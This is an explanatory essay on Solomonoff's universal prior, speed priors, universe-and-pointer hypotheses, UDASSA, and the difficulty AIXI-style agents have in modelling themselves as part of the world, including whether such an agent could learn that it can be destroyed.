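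The universal prior avoids both problems and still gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed four ways to extrapolate a sequence of symbols. One used Bayes' rule, with priors based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce the sequence. He presented few rigorous results and was not certain that all four methods were equivalent. Leonid Levin made the approach rigorous around 1970. The approach applies to any sequence of bits, including a record of a reasoner's experiences.

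### A machine fed with coin flips

The definition uses a universal monotone machine, which reads its program from an input tape one bit at a time and cannot go back. It has a separate work tape, and it writes its results on an output tape, where it cannot erase anything. Suppose a fair coin flip decides each input bit. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

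A particular program of 20 bits comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰, because 20 coin flips all have to land the right way. M(x) adds up these probabilities for every minimal program that produces x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal if removing its last bit would stop the machine from printing all of x. Without this restriction, the sum would be infinite. If 101 makes the machine print x, then so do 1010 and 1011, and the four strings that extend those by one more bit. Each round of extensions would add another 1/8 to the sum. No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so a sequence of coin flips can start with at most one of them, and their probabilities add up to at most one.

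A toy machine shows how the sum works. It is not universal, since it has only three behaviours:

| First input bits | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Prints 1s forever |
| 10 | Copies every later input bit to the output |
| 11 | Prints a single 1 and then nothing more |

Three minimal programs, 0, 11 and 101, produce an output that begins with 1, so M(1) = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. Only the minimal program 100 produces an output that begins with 0, so M(0) = 1/8.

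Rathmanner and Hutter derive the same weights from the principle of indifference. Suppose a program of at most 100 bits generates the world, and every 100-bit string is equally probable. A 60-bit program leaves 40 bits that the machine never reads, so 2⁴⁰ strings begin with it and behave identically. Only 2¹⁰ strings begin with a given 90-bit program, so the 60-bit program is about a billion times as probable. This derivation calls for caution, because the chances of Huemer's traveller depended on whether durations or speeds were treated as equally probable. Sterkenburg (2026) also notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that a biased coin, combined with suitable universal machines, generates exactly the same family of priors as a fair one.

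### Where does the missing probability go?

On the toy machine, M(11) = 9/16 and M(10) = 1/16. Together they come to 10/16, which is less than the 14/16 for M(1). The missing 4/16 belongs to the program 11, which prints one 1 and falls silent. Universal machines have many programs like this. Some halt, while others keep computing forever without printing anything else. In general,

M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x)

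where x0 and x1 are the string x followed by a 0 or a 1. A function that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure, while a measure loses none.

A reasoner might interpret the loss as the chance that its experience will end. Sterkenburg finds this odd, because a reasoner that takes the possibility seriously could reserve a pattern of bits to stand for the end. Solomonoff instead normalised the prior by scaling up the probabilities of the two continuations until they add up to one:

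probability that a 1 comes next = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

After one 1 on the toy machine, this gives 0.9 for another 1 and 0.1 for a 0.

Normalising M loses a useful property, which is that a computer can approximate M(x) from below. The computer runs all programs for more and more steps and adds a program's probability to the total once it has printed x. The estimate never falls or exceeds M(x), although no general method can determine how far it still has to rise. Functions that can be approximated this way are called lower semicomputable. The normalised prior divides one rising estimate by another, so its estimates can move in either direction, and Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, notes that it is not lower semicomputable.

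### The same prior as a mixture of laws

The coin-flip definition also covers possible universes whose laws involve chance, because the early input bits can encode a law and the later ones can supply the chance events. On the toy machine, the prefix 10 encodes the law "fair coin", and the machine then copies its random input to its output. Each particular run of n outcomes has probability 2⁻² × 2⁻ⁿ, where the first factor comes from the prefix and the second from the flips. A longer prefix could instead make the machine turn fair coin flips into throws of a loaded die.

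A universal machine has a prefix for every monotone machine, telling it which one to imitate. Grouping programs by their prefixes turns M into a weighted average:

M(x) = sum of w(ν) × ν(x), over all lower-semicomputable semimeasures ν

Each ν is a law, which may be probabilistic. Its prior is w(ν), and ν(x) is the likelihood it gives to x. Hutter sets w(ν) to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the law's description length, and the resulting mixture agrees with M up to a constant factor. A better choice of weights removes this factor. Sterkenburg describes a theorem that the universal priors definable by coin flips are exactly the mixtures with computable weights.

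The list of possible laws includes some that lose probability because no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. To do that, it would have to determine which machines eventually stop producing output. A program can, however, list all the monotone machines, and these generate exactly the lower-semicomputable semimeasures.

### Ten 1s in a row

Suppose a reasoner considers only two laws. "Always 1" takes 10 bits to describe and "fair coin" takes 6, so their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻⁶. The reasoner then sees a run of 1s.

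| 1s seen | "Always 1": weight × likelihood | "Fair coin": weight × likelihood | Odds for "always 1" | Probability of another 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁶ | 1 to 16 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁶ | 64 to 1 | 0.99 |

"Fair coin" starts with an advantage of four bits and loses one bit with each 1, so the two laws are equally probable after four 1s. After ten 1s, the probability of another 1 is 64/65 × 1 + 1/65 × 1/2, or about 0.992. If a 0 came next, the probability of "always 1" would drop to zero, and "fair coin" would be the only law left.

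The full prior includes many more laws that fit the data, such as "ten 1s and then only 0s". A program for this law must specify the number ten, which normally makes it longer than a program for "always 1". Both laws predict the first ten digits perfectly, so those digits don't change the odds between them.

Likewise, if the demon's perfect imitation needed 20 more bits than the ordinary universe, it would always be about a million times less probable. A solipsist would object that a program might describe only the stream of experience, not a universe behind it.

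### How quickly do the predictions improve?

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictions converge on the true probabilities if the process that generates the bits is computable. This means that a program can calculate the probability of each next bit from the bits before it. The process can be deterministic or involve chance. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to a 0 and the true probability, and square it. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states the theorem as a limit on the expected total:

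expected sum of all squared errors ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 / 2

Here K(μ) is the description length of the true process μ, and ln 2 is about 0.693. If the process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347, however many predictions the reasoner makes. Hutter's version adds a constant that does not depend on the number of predictions. Because the total of the squared errors is finite even over infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability one.

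*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a short proof for deterministic sequences, the easiest case to follow. The mixture contains the true law with weight 2^(−K), and that law gives the true sequence probability one, so the mixture's probability for the true sequence never falls below 2^(−K), however long the sequence gets. This probability is the product of the probabilities the mixture gave to each correct bit in turn. Each factor of 1/2 or less at least halves the product, so there can be at most K of them. If the law is 1,000 bits long, the reasoner will give the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,000 times, even if it predicts forever.

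This limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Suppose the true law is a million 1s followed by only 0s. Its program is short, because a million is easy to specify. A reasoner that has seen a million 1s will be almost certain that another is coming, and it will be wrong. This mistake adds less than one unit to the total error, which the theorem allows to reach several hundred, so it is compatible with the theorem. The reasoner also does not know the true law's description length, so it cannot work out how much more error the theorem allows.

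Rathmanner and Hutter report that after a sequence of n 1s, M predicts a 0 next with probability roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the description length of n. This probability does not fall steadily as n grows. It is higher after exactly a million 1s than after most other seven-digit numbers of 1s, because "a million 1s and then a 0" has a short program. They admit that this may seem absurd, but see some sense in being cautious about simple numbers.

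The theorem also requires the true process to be computable. Rathmanner and Hutter think this is a very weak assumption, because any physical system we know of follows precise rules that a machine can calculate, given a source of randomness where quantum mechanics requires one. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about nature that is hard to evaluate.

One guarantee holds without this assumption. Suppose a predictor's loss is one bit when it gave probability 1/2 to what happened, two bits when it gave 1/4, and so on. Sterkenburg shows that on any sequence, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on that predictor's weight. The universal mixture therefore does almost as well as the best computable predictor, even in a universe that no program can generate. But a reasoner limited to computable methods cannot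 use the universal mixture, because its predictions are not computable.

### From sequences to whole universes

Solomonoff used the prior to predict sequences. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, applied it to the histories of universes. He assumed that a universe changes in separate time steps and that a finite number of bits describes its state at each step. A program can then print the universe's history as a sequence of bit strings separated by commas, beginning with the big bang.

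Schmidhuber imagined a Great Programmer who runs every program on one computer. The first program gets every second step, the second program gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. A program that never stops therefore does not keep the others from running, and the computer eventually computes every time step of every computable universe. The inhabitants would not notice the delays, because everything in their universe, including their clocks and thoughts, pauses together.

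The program that computes all the universes is very short, while most individual histories have no description much shorter than themselves. Schmidhuber concluded that computing all the universes takes less information than computing just one, unless that one is unusually regular. The inhabitants still can't tell from this which history is theirs, so they need a prior to predict what will happen to them.

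Schmidhuber used a version of the universal prior to spread probability over possible universes. Our universe's history seems highly regular so far. Electrons all appear to behave alike, and dropped bread lands on the floor. Many programs begin by printing this history and then continue in different ways, but the short ones have most of the probability. Schmidhuber inferred that a short program probably runs our universe, and that we may hope the universe stays regular. Quantum events look random, and if they really are, they would add a great deal of information to the history. He suggested that a short program might be generating them and that they only look random.

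In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber added a rule for a reasoner that asks which universe it is in. The reasoner discards every universe that does not contain it and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so any two remaining universes keep the relative odds they had under the prior. The rule depends only on whether a universe contains the reasoner, not on where the reasoner is in it or how many copies there are.

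### A penalty for slow universes

The Great Programmer of 1997 had unlimited time. In 2000, Schmidhuber proposed that whoever calculated our universe faced limits on time and memory, so universes that take longer to compute should be less probable. He postulated that all the histories that take more than t steps to compute should have a combined probability inversely proportional to t. The resulting speed prior has a simple procedure behind it:

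1. Flip a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i flips, allow the machine 2ⁱ steps.
2. Run the machine on random input bits, and halve the remaining allowance whenever it reads a new one.
3. Stop when the allowance runs out.

The speed prior of a string is the probability that the machine prints it before stopping. A long program is penalised twice, because all its bits have to come up by chance and each one halves the time left. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that a program of length l that needs t steps contributes about 2^(−2l)/t. It also proposes a variant in which the contribution is 2^(−l)/t, so adding one bit halves it, as does doubling the running time.

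The choice between these priors can change which universe is more probable. Suppose one universe has a 100-bit program that needs 2⁵⁰ steps, and another has a 120-bit program that needs 2²⁰.

| Prior | Shorter, slower program | Longer, faster program | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁰ | Shorter, by a factor of about a million |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | about 2⁻²⁵⁰ | about 2⁻²⁶⁰ | Shorter, by a factor of about a thousand |
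| Filan and colleagues' variant | 2⁻¹⁵⁰ | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ | Faster, by a factor of about a thousand |

Schmidhuber drew two predictions about our universe from the speed prior. The first is that the probability of it lasting 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so it has at most about a one in a thousand chance of lasting a thousand times longer. The second is that apparently random events, such as radioactive decay, follow a hidden pattern that a short and fast program can generate. Finding such a pattern would be strong evidence for his view, but failing to find one would be much weaker evidence against it, because the output of a good pseudorandom generator is very hard to tell from noise. Both predictions depend on his postulate about the resources of whoever computes the universe, which nobody inside the universe can check.

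To predict well, a speed prior needs a stronger assumption than computability. Filan and colleagues prove that their variant predicts well if the true probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. If the sequence is also deterministic, the number of mistakes grows no faster than the logarithm of its length. They prove the same limit for Schmidhuber's version on deterministic sequences, but leave open how well it predicts when chance is involved. Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors are computable. But the known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for the variant, and Filan and colleagues prove that no method can compute either in polynomial time.

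## Does the universal prior describe a world or only a stream of experience?

Schmidhuber used the universal prior to weigh whole histories of universes, but a reasoner receives only one sequence of experiences. The prior gives that sequence a probability by adding up the weights of the programs that print it. Since this definition does not mention universes, the prior can support belief in an external world only through programs that describe one.

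### One sequence, or a world that contains it?

The online post *Solomonoff's solipsism* argues that the probability that solipsism is false is zero, because the prior gives all the probability to sequences of states in which each state has exactly one successor. It also infers that some kind of solitary afterlife is quite probable, because a sequence that stops needs a longer program than one that continues.

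Commenters replied that this confuses a hypothesis with its predictions. A program can compute the laws of a universe and 13.7 billion years of its history, find one observer in it, and print only the sequence of signals from that observer's senses. It could even compute a universe that lasts forever and print a sequence that soon ends, because the camera supplying the data is about to break. The author then limited the claim to deterministic machines. A commenter answered that nondeterministic machines compute the same functions, so the restriction makes no difference.

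A stronger objection in the same discussion is that, although a larger reality could contain the sequence, Solomonoff's theory does not include one. This is true of the definition. M(x) depends on what the machine writes on its output tape, while a simulated universe would be on the work tape, which the formula ignores. The prior therefore assigns no probability, not even zero, to the claim that other people exist. To get one, a reasoner has to add a rule for sorting programs by their intermediate computations.

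### Programs that only predict

Instrumentalists, who regard scientific theories as tools for predicting observations that need not describe anything behind them, can object to any such sorting rule. The equation F = ma has the same form as P = IV, the formula for power in an electric circuit. Students learn from their teachers, not from the symbols, that the first is about force, mass and acceleration. A programmer may call a variable MASS, but the program would run the same way if the name were X7, and a universal machine runs bare instructions without any names. To find electrons in such a program, someone would have to work back from the instructions to equations, and from the equations to things. Neither step follows a formal method. So a purely formal prior only predicts experience, and if a person interprets its programs, the picture of a world comes partly from that person.

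Physicists also have to work out what their equations describe. They still disagree about quantum mechanics, but few conclude that its equations describe nothing. A realist can reply that the world has at least the structure that the program computes, meaning its states and the rules by which they follow one another. This claim is weaker than "there are electrons" but stronger than "experiences occur". It leaves open which program has the right structure, because programs with different inner workings can print the same sequence, and further experience never changes the relative odds of programs whose outputs keep matching.

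Instrumentalism about programs does not imply solipsism either. In *chantiel's shortform*, a commenter replying to chantiel holds that models are at best predictors of sensory experience and may all be completely wrong, but emphatically denies that this makes reality subjective.

### A universe and a pointer

The usual rule sorts programs by whether they have two parts. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2011) describes his own thoughts by giving the law of a universe and then directions for finding himself in it. These directions, called the pointer, must pick out a place and a time and specify which physical states count as which experiences. Some theories use separate bridge hypotheses to match states to experiences.

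If every hypothesis has this form, the reasoner can compare universes. For experiences x, the probability of a universe U is proportional to

2^(−length of U's program) × sum of 2^(−length of s), over all pointers s that find x in U

A universe gains from having a short program, from having short pointers to x, and from having many of them.

The formula suggests defining the real world as the universe in the shortest hypotheses that yield a reasoner's experiences. Under this definition, a reasoner who says that there is a table in front of it means that this universe has a table near the place the pointer specifies. The definition uses only experiences and calculation, but unlike phenomenalism, it distinguishes the ordinary universe from the demon's. However, if a demon with a long program really were deceiving the reasoner, the ordinary universe would still be the real one by definition.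 The reasoner can avoid this problem by using the formula as a rule for what to believe about the world rather than as a definition of "real".

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) uses an extreme example to show why the pointer's length has to count. Joining the binary numbers in order, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, gives an endless string that a very short program can print. The string contains every finite string, including a complete recording of our universe if such a recording is finite. Judged by program length alone, this program would beat every theory in physics. But nobody can predict anything from the string without knowing where in it they are, and a pointer to the recording is about as long as the recording itself.

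Hutter therefore adds the length of the program for the universe to that of a second program, which extracts the observer's data as a video camera placed in that universe would. He selects the pair with the smallest total length among those that reproduce all past observations exactly.

He finds that specifying a person's location in a universe like ours takes very few bits. Perhaps 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 pick out one person from seven billion, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for known physics would fill about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, although the shortest version might be a tenth of that.

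The same sum explains why astronomers were right to put the Sun at the centre. The laws became simpler, but the pointer grew, because it now had to convert the planets' positions around the Sun into what someone on Earth sees. The new theory is better if the laws shrink by more than the pointer grows.

For universes that involve chance, Hutter adds a term for whatever the theory fails to predict:

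total = length of universe program + length of pointer + |log₂ P(experiences)|

### When is the world the shorter explanation?

A solipsist can offer two kinds of alternative to a universe and pointer. One is a raw list of every experience in full. The other is a program that generates experience without a world, using regularities such as "the next image usually resembles the last". The table compares all three. It uses Hutter's figure for physics and assumes about 10,000 bits for a pointer that can read a person's nerve signals. It also assumes that the universe leaves 0.1 bits of surprise per bit of experience, while the worldless program is 40,000 bits long and leaves 0.3. Apart from Hutter's figure, these numbers are only illustrative.

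| Length of record | Raw list | Worldless program | Universe and pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | 10,000 | 43,000 | 171,000 |
| 100,000 bits | 100,000 | 70,000 | 180,000 |
| 10,000,000 bits | 10,000,000 | 3,040,000 | 1,170,000 |

The raw list is best while the record is short. The worldless program overtakes it at about 57,000 bits, and the universe overtakes the worldless program at 650,000. The universe's advantage then grows by a fifth of a bit for every bit of experience. This depends on assuming that the universe predicts better. If the worldless program also left only 0.1 bits of surprise per bit of experience, it would stay 130,000 bits ahead however long the record grew.

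A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the prior must favor solipsism, because a universe and a pointer together determine the experience and so must be at least as complex as the experience alone. Christiano answered that complexity here means the length of the shortest program, and that the shortest program for his thoughts may be the one that computes a universe and points into it. The commenter's inequality is true, but it doesn't rule this out, because it allows the same program to be the shortest for both the experience and the universe with its pointer.

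Nobody knows whether they are the same, because nobody knows the shortest program for any long record of experience. The commenter asked whether the mind of Socrates, or of a cow, really has all of modern physics hidden in its state, and found either answer very hard to justify. Compressing such a state might produce a universe much smaller than the real one and very different.

Some doubt that the best predictors contain universes. The space of programs is enormous and includes constructions nobody would think of, so there is little reason to expect the best one to look natural to people. It might be more like an ingenious reasoner guessing the next bit. Even a program that does compute our universe might point to the wrong thing in it. Suppose someone copies all their visual experience onto a hard disk. A pointer to the disk could reproduce the past perfectly and take fewer bits to specify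 than a pointer to the person's eyes. It would then predict whatever follows the recording on the disk, perhaps a long run of zeros.

Another argument is that a full simulation would be too long, because specifying the universe's starting state and all the random quantum events in an observer's past would take more bits than listing the observer's experiences without compression. If so, the universal prior would give more weight to the raw list than to the simulation.

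This argument fails if the reasoner adds up all the programs that yield its experiences, as the universal prior does. Specifying whether an atom in a distant galaxy has decayed halves the probability of each detailed history, but it also doubles the number of histories that lead to the same experiences, so their total probability stays the same. Only chance events that affect the experiences add to Hutter's third term. The same goes for details of the starting state, provided a short program can generate the range of possible starting states with suitable probabilities.

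This reply doesn't settle the general doubt about the shape of the best program. A worldless program would still have to correctly predict every instrument reading a physicist takes. If part of it functions as physics, it is hard to say what makes the program worldless. A program might also compute a universe without a separate pointer. For instance, it could reuse the bits that encode the laws as coordinates for the observer, and the reasoner then couldn't measure the lengths of the two parts separately.

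### One program for every universe

Hutter's accounting leaves open where the universe ends and the pointer begins. A short program can run all programs in turn, as Schmidhuber's Great Programmer does. Every hypothesis could use this program as its universe, and the pointer could then contain the laws of one universe as well as the directions within it. Hutter shows that this adds only a constant number of bits to the total.

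Hutter also suggests, tentatively, that a non-trivial universe program in the best pair might be evidence for an objective reality. But the laws can be moved into the pointer with almost no increase in total length, so it can hardly matter which half of the pair contains them. It would be better evidence if the best program contained laws for much more than the observer, wherever in the program they were. Hutter's construction cannot establish an objective world by itself, because he assumes that one exists.

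A reasoner could adopt this arrangement permanently, treating a single universal program as the world and everything else as a matter of location within it. Yesterday, another country, another branch of a quantum experiment and a universe that matches *The Lord of the Rings* would all be places in the same world. Learning how things are would always mean learning where one is. Nothing possible would be ruled out, but some places would have more weight, or measure, than others.

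The predictions would stay almost the same, but the proposed definition of the real world would become useless, because an ordinary person and a demon's victim would both live in the universal program. The reasoner would need another way to identify its own surroundings. It could include whatever can affect it, but cause and effect are hard to recover from a program that runs everything. The order of computation does not help, because two machines can compute the same events in different orders. And if one universe contained an encrypted simulation of another, an outside observer could not tell which simulated events caused which.

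The pointer must also lead to an experience, not just to some text. Suppose a stranger begins a sentence with "I'm from". "Nuuk" is a shorter word than "California", so a prior over programs that only print the sentence might give "Nuuk" a higher probability. But most listeners should expect to hear "California", because far more people come from there. To give "California" the higher probability, the pointer has to lead to someone hearing the sentence.

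### Weighing moments of experience

So far, the prior has applied to a record that grows over time. UDASSA (short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption") is a theory that applies it to single moments. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed the theory on a mailing list called the everything-list, and Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. Christiano later added a note to his post saying his idea was the same as Dai's.

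Hal Finney set out the theory in *Summary of UDASSA*. An observer-moment is a stretch of experience so short that the observer notices no change in it. Its measure is the probability that a universal machine prints it when running a random program. A reasoner should then treat its present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted by measure.

Finney (2005), in *Re: Which is Fundamental?*, wrote that observer-moments are our raw experiences and that the world is the hypothesis that explains them. But he strongly suspected that most of the measure of observers like us comes from programs that first create a universe and then select an observer in it, because a program that built the observer directly would need to contain far more information.

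Christiano accepted that his version was "defined by" solipsism, since it applies the prior to a subjective state rather than to a universe with a marked location. He added that this solipsism was empty, because other people probably have mental states that are just as easy to describe. On this view, my evidence concerns only my own experience, but the best explanation of it gives similar weight to the experiences of everyone around me.

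Finney also held that only information objects exist, including universes, numbers and observers, and that you are more likely to be an object with high measure. He noticed that this seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3, and proposed comparing only objects whose nature and complexity resemble our own. A reasoner can use the prior without accepting these claims, because it needs to assume only that a program generates its experiences.

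UDASSA is attractive partly because it can handle infinite universes. Suppose there are infinitely many rooms, numbered from 1, and each contains someone with exactly my experiences. I can't give all of them the same probability. But if a pointer has to include the room number, one standard code uses 1 bit for room 1, 3 bits each for rooms 2 and 3, 5 bits each for rooms 4 to 7, and so on. Each extra bit halves the probability, so room 1 gets 1/2, the next two rooms get 1/8 each and the next four get 1/32 each. Over all the rooms, the probabilities add up to one.

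The theory might also help with Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from scattered particles. If the universe lasts long enough, they could vastly outnumber ordinary brains, and a reasoner that counted all brains equally would conclude that it was probably a Boltzmann brain. The theory instead gives a brain less weight the more bits it takes to point to it. One way to point to a Boltzmann brain is to point to an ordinary person and add "now find the first chance copy". If the addition takes 20 bits, that copy has about a millionth of the person's weight. This is small enough for most purposes, but far larger than if the pointer had to give the copy's exact place and time, which seems to take an enormous number of bits.

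Christiano applied the theory to a simulated mind on a computer two atoms thick. Splitting the computer into two layers, each one atom thick, doubles the number of copies of the mind. He argued that, at least in some circumstances, each copy also becomes harder to specify, by just enough to cancel the increase. His argument assumes that pointers pick out minds by their atoms. A pointer that picked out whole computers would give a different answer, and nobody has shown which kind is shorter.

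The same uncertainty affects simpler cases. Suppose a fair coin decides whether there will be one copy of me or two with identical experiences. If each copy has its own pointer of the same length, the probability of one copy is 1/3. If the shortest pointer instead chooses at random among the copies in a universe, the probability is 1/2. A reasoner would have to know the shortest pointers to decide between these answers. Guessing at them is not much like simplifying the calculation, because the guess alone can determine the answer, while a quick estimate with Bayes' rule has the same structure as the full calculation.

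Dai eventually gave up the theory. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, he described a choice in which the theory would give him a 0.91 probability of being in one kind of universe. He would still bet on the other kind, because that bet would leave his survivors financially supported in nine times as many universes. The number of copies of himself in each universe did not affect the outcome he cared about. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) also worried that people might build the theory into an AI, which could then never accept that something non-computable exists, whatever evidence it saw. He still thought the theory could serve as a stepping stone to a more general account of rationality.

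### Are simple places too probable?

The room numbers that make the infinite case workable also produce strange results in small cases. Suppose there are only two rooms, with identical people in them. Under the same code, each should be 80 per cent sure of being in room 1. If both can take a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2, each expects to gain $10 and accepts. Together they always lose $40. The two people are equally real and have the same experiences, so it is hard to see why the length of a room's number should affect how likely they are to be in it. Real pointers probably do not use room numbers, but any method they use will make some people easier to point to than others.

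The objection also applies to our own place in the universe. If shorter pointers are more probable, a reasoner should expect its place to have a short description. Even if all the pointers of length n together get a share proportional to 1/n², which falls quite slowly, the chance of needing one of at least 1,000 bits is below one in 1,000. Our place does not seem to have such a short description. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of an experiment happens in some branch of the universe. A pointer to one branch then needs about one bit for each experiment with two equally likely outcomes, so a million such outcomes with no pattern would need about a million bits. A reasoner that expected a short pointer would have to believe, as Schmidhuber did, that a hidden pattern lies behind quantum events, and also behind any constant of nature whose digits looked arbitrary.

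The remedy is to spread the prior over probability distributions instead of individual places. Each hypothesis is then a short program describing a distribution from which the reasoner's experiences are drawn. "Choose a branch by tossing fair coins" might take 20 bits. After 1,000 tosses, each branch has a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, but their total stays at 2⁻²⁰ however many tosses there are. Nearly all of these branches look patternless, so a reasoner in one has no reason to be surprised.

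The universal prior already works this way, since its mixture includes laws of chance. The objection therefore applies to a simplified version in which a short deterministic program must produce the experiences, not to Solomonoff's full prior.

Simple outcomes keep some advantage. A commenter asked Christiano whether he would expect ten heads in a row more often than one time in 1,024, since that outcome is so simple. Christiano said that the probability might be slightly higher, and that the same happens in ordinary Solomonoff induction. For example, a reasoner that gives one chance in 1,000 to a law that the coin always lands heads expects ten heads with a probability of about 0.002, roughly double the usual figure. The commenter replied that he had tried such experiments a few times and that the results counted against a strong preference for simple outcomes. But a few runs of coin tosses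 are far too few to detect a preference as small as the one in this example.

Under UDASSA, moments of experience in easily described places also get more measure, and people could create such places deliberately. A civilisation might build the largest golden obelisk in the universe so that "beside the largest obelisk" became a short pointer to its members. Their moments of experience would then gain measure, and any rival civilisation that wanted more measure would have a reason to build a larger obelisk.

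## What changes when the reasoner is part of the universe it describes?

A universe and a pointer together specify what a reasoner experiences, but the reasoner's own calculations could take place outside that universe. Real reasoners think with brains or computers, which events in the universe can damage or improve, so a complete hypothesis about the universe should also cover the reasoner's thinking. Leaving it out matters most for a reasoner that acts on its predictions.

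### AIXI

AIXI is an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined by adding a rule for choosing actions to Solomonoff's prior. At each step, it sends an action to its environment and receives a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. Its hypotheses are programs that read the actions and print the percepts. For actions a, the weight of the percepts e is

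ξ(e | a) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that print e when given a

AIXI discards the programs that predicted its past percepts incorrectly and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating the player.

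AIXI cannot consider the hypothesis that its environment contains it, because all the environments it considers are lower semicomputable and AIXI is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that other agents cause the same problem. If AIXI meets another AIXI agent, the true environment is missing from its hypotheses.

AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limited computing power, also cannot include itself among the programs it considers. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps, but it needs about t × 2^l steps for each decision.

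### Can AIXI learn that it can die?

Suppose AIXI controls a robot that could drop an anvil on the computer running AIXI. AIXI may predict the anvil's fall perfectly, but it has no hypothesis in which the impact stops its own reasoning. It also can't learn directly from its past percepts what follows the impact, because many programs fit those percepts but predict different outcomes.

Some programs stop printing. Bensinger (2014) argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that such a program predicts the end of everything, but a physical reasoner needs hypotheses in which the world continues without it.

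A commenter on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014) argued that "destroys me" can mean a permanent loss of the ability to gain reward. AIXI can represent this as a black image and zero reward forever. Bensinger accepted the point but answered that a reasoner must know more than when it will die. It should know everything useful about the physical conditions for its thinking, including whether extra memory would improve that thinking.

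AIXI would also need some reason to expect endless zeros after the anvil. Readers of *The Problem with AIXI* suggested experiences that might provide one:

- Several computers in different places could run one AIXI together. Each time one broke, AIXI would lose its camera and controls there, and it might infer what losing all of them would mean. A critic answered that it might learn only that destroying a certain building makes a city look black.
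- AIXI could watch the destruction of an identical twin. A critic answered that this would be just another input, since the survivor's own inputs continue. Another reader then proposed letting several copies of AIXItl read one another's inputs. After an anvil crushed one, the others would read garbage from it, and might expect the same for themselves if the simplest program treated all the machines alike.

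Engineers could also punish AIXI whenever it went near a cliff. *The Problem with AIXI* objects that this relies on tricking a superb predictor into expecting a punishment that would not happen.

A more promising proposal is to interfere harmlessly with the computer, so that the robot's arm sometimes does things AIXI did not choose. If AIXI recalculates what it would have chosen at each past step and compares this with what the arm did, it could learn which physical events disrupt its actions and infer that a falling anvil would disrupt them permanently. It would then avoid the anvil without ever representing its choices as something the computer produces.

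People believed in immaterial souls for centuries and still avoided cliffs, but they had pain to teach them caution. A parent in the same discussion doubted that small children would survive without supervision. Nobody has proved that AIXI would destroy itself, or that it would learn not to. Bensinger said his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death but later formed one. The replies make it plausible that AIXI could learn to be careful, but they do not add the missing hypothesis.

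### Bridge hypotheses

*Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020) describes the open problem of designing a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the world it reasons about. Physical theories describe particles or fields, but a reasoner's data might be patches of colour. A bridge hypothesis connects the two by proposing which physical states go with which experiences, and the reasoner can revise it like any other belief.

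Imagine a reasoner that sees four patches of colour at a time, each cyan (C), yellow (Y) or magenta (M). So far it has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY. It supposes that it is the middle tile in a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that the patches show its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, in that order. Two of its hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

| Hypothesis | Bridge | Laws of the grid |
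|---|---|---|
| A | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, with several special rules and exceptions |
| B | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes |

Hypothesis A has a simpler bridge than B but more complex laws. They differ on the present state of the grid and on what the reasoner will see later. If A needed 40 bits for its laws and 5 for its bridge, while B needed 25 and 15, B would be 32 times as probable until new evidence changed the odds.

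The example shows why bridges need priors of their own. If complicated bridges carried no penalty, the reasoner could conclude that the whole universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some part of the reasoner's experience. If only the simplest bridges were allowed, the reasoner would conclude that the world is made of objects shaped like its own mental states.

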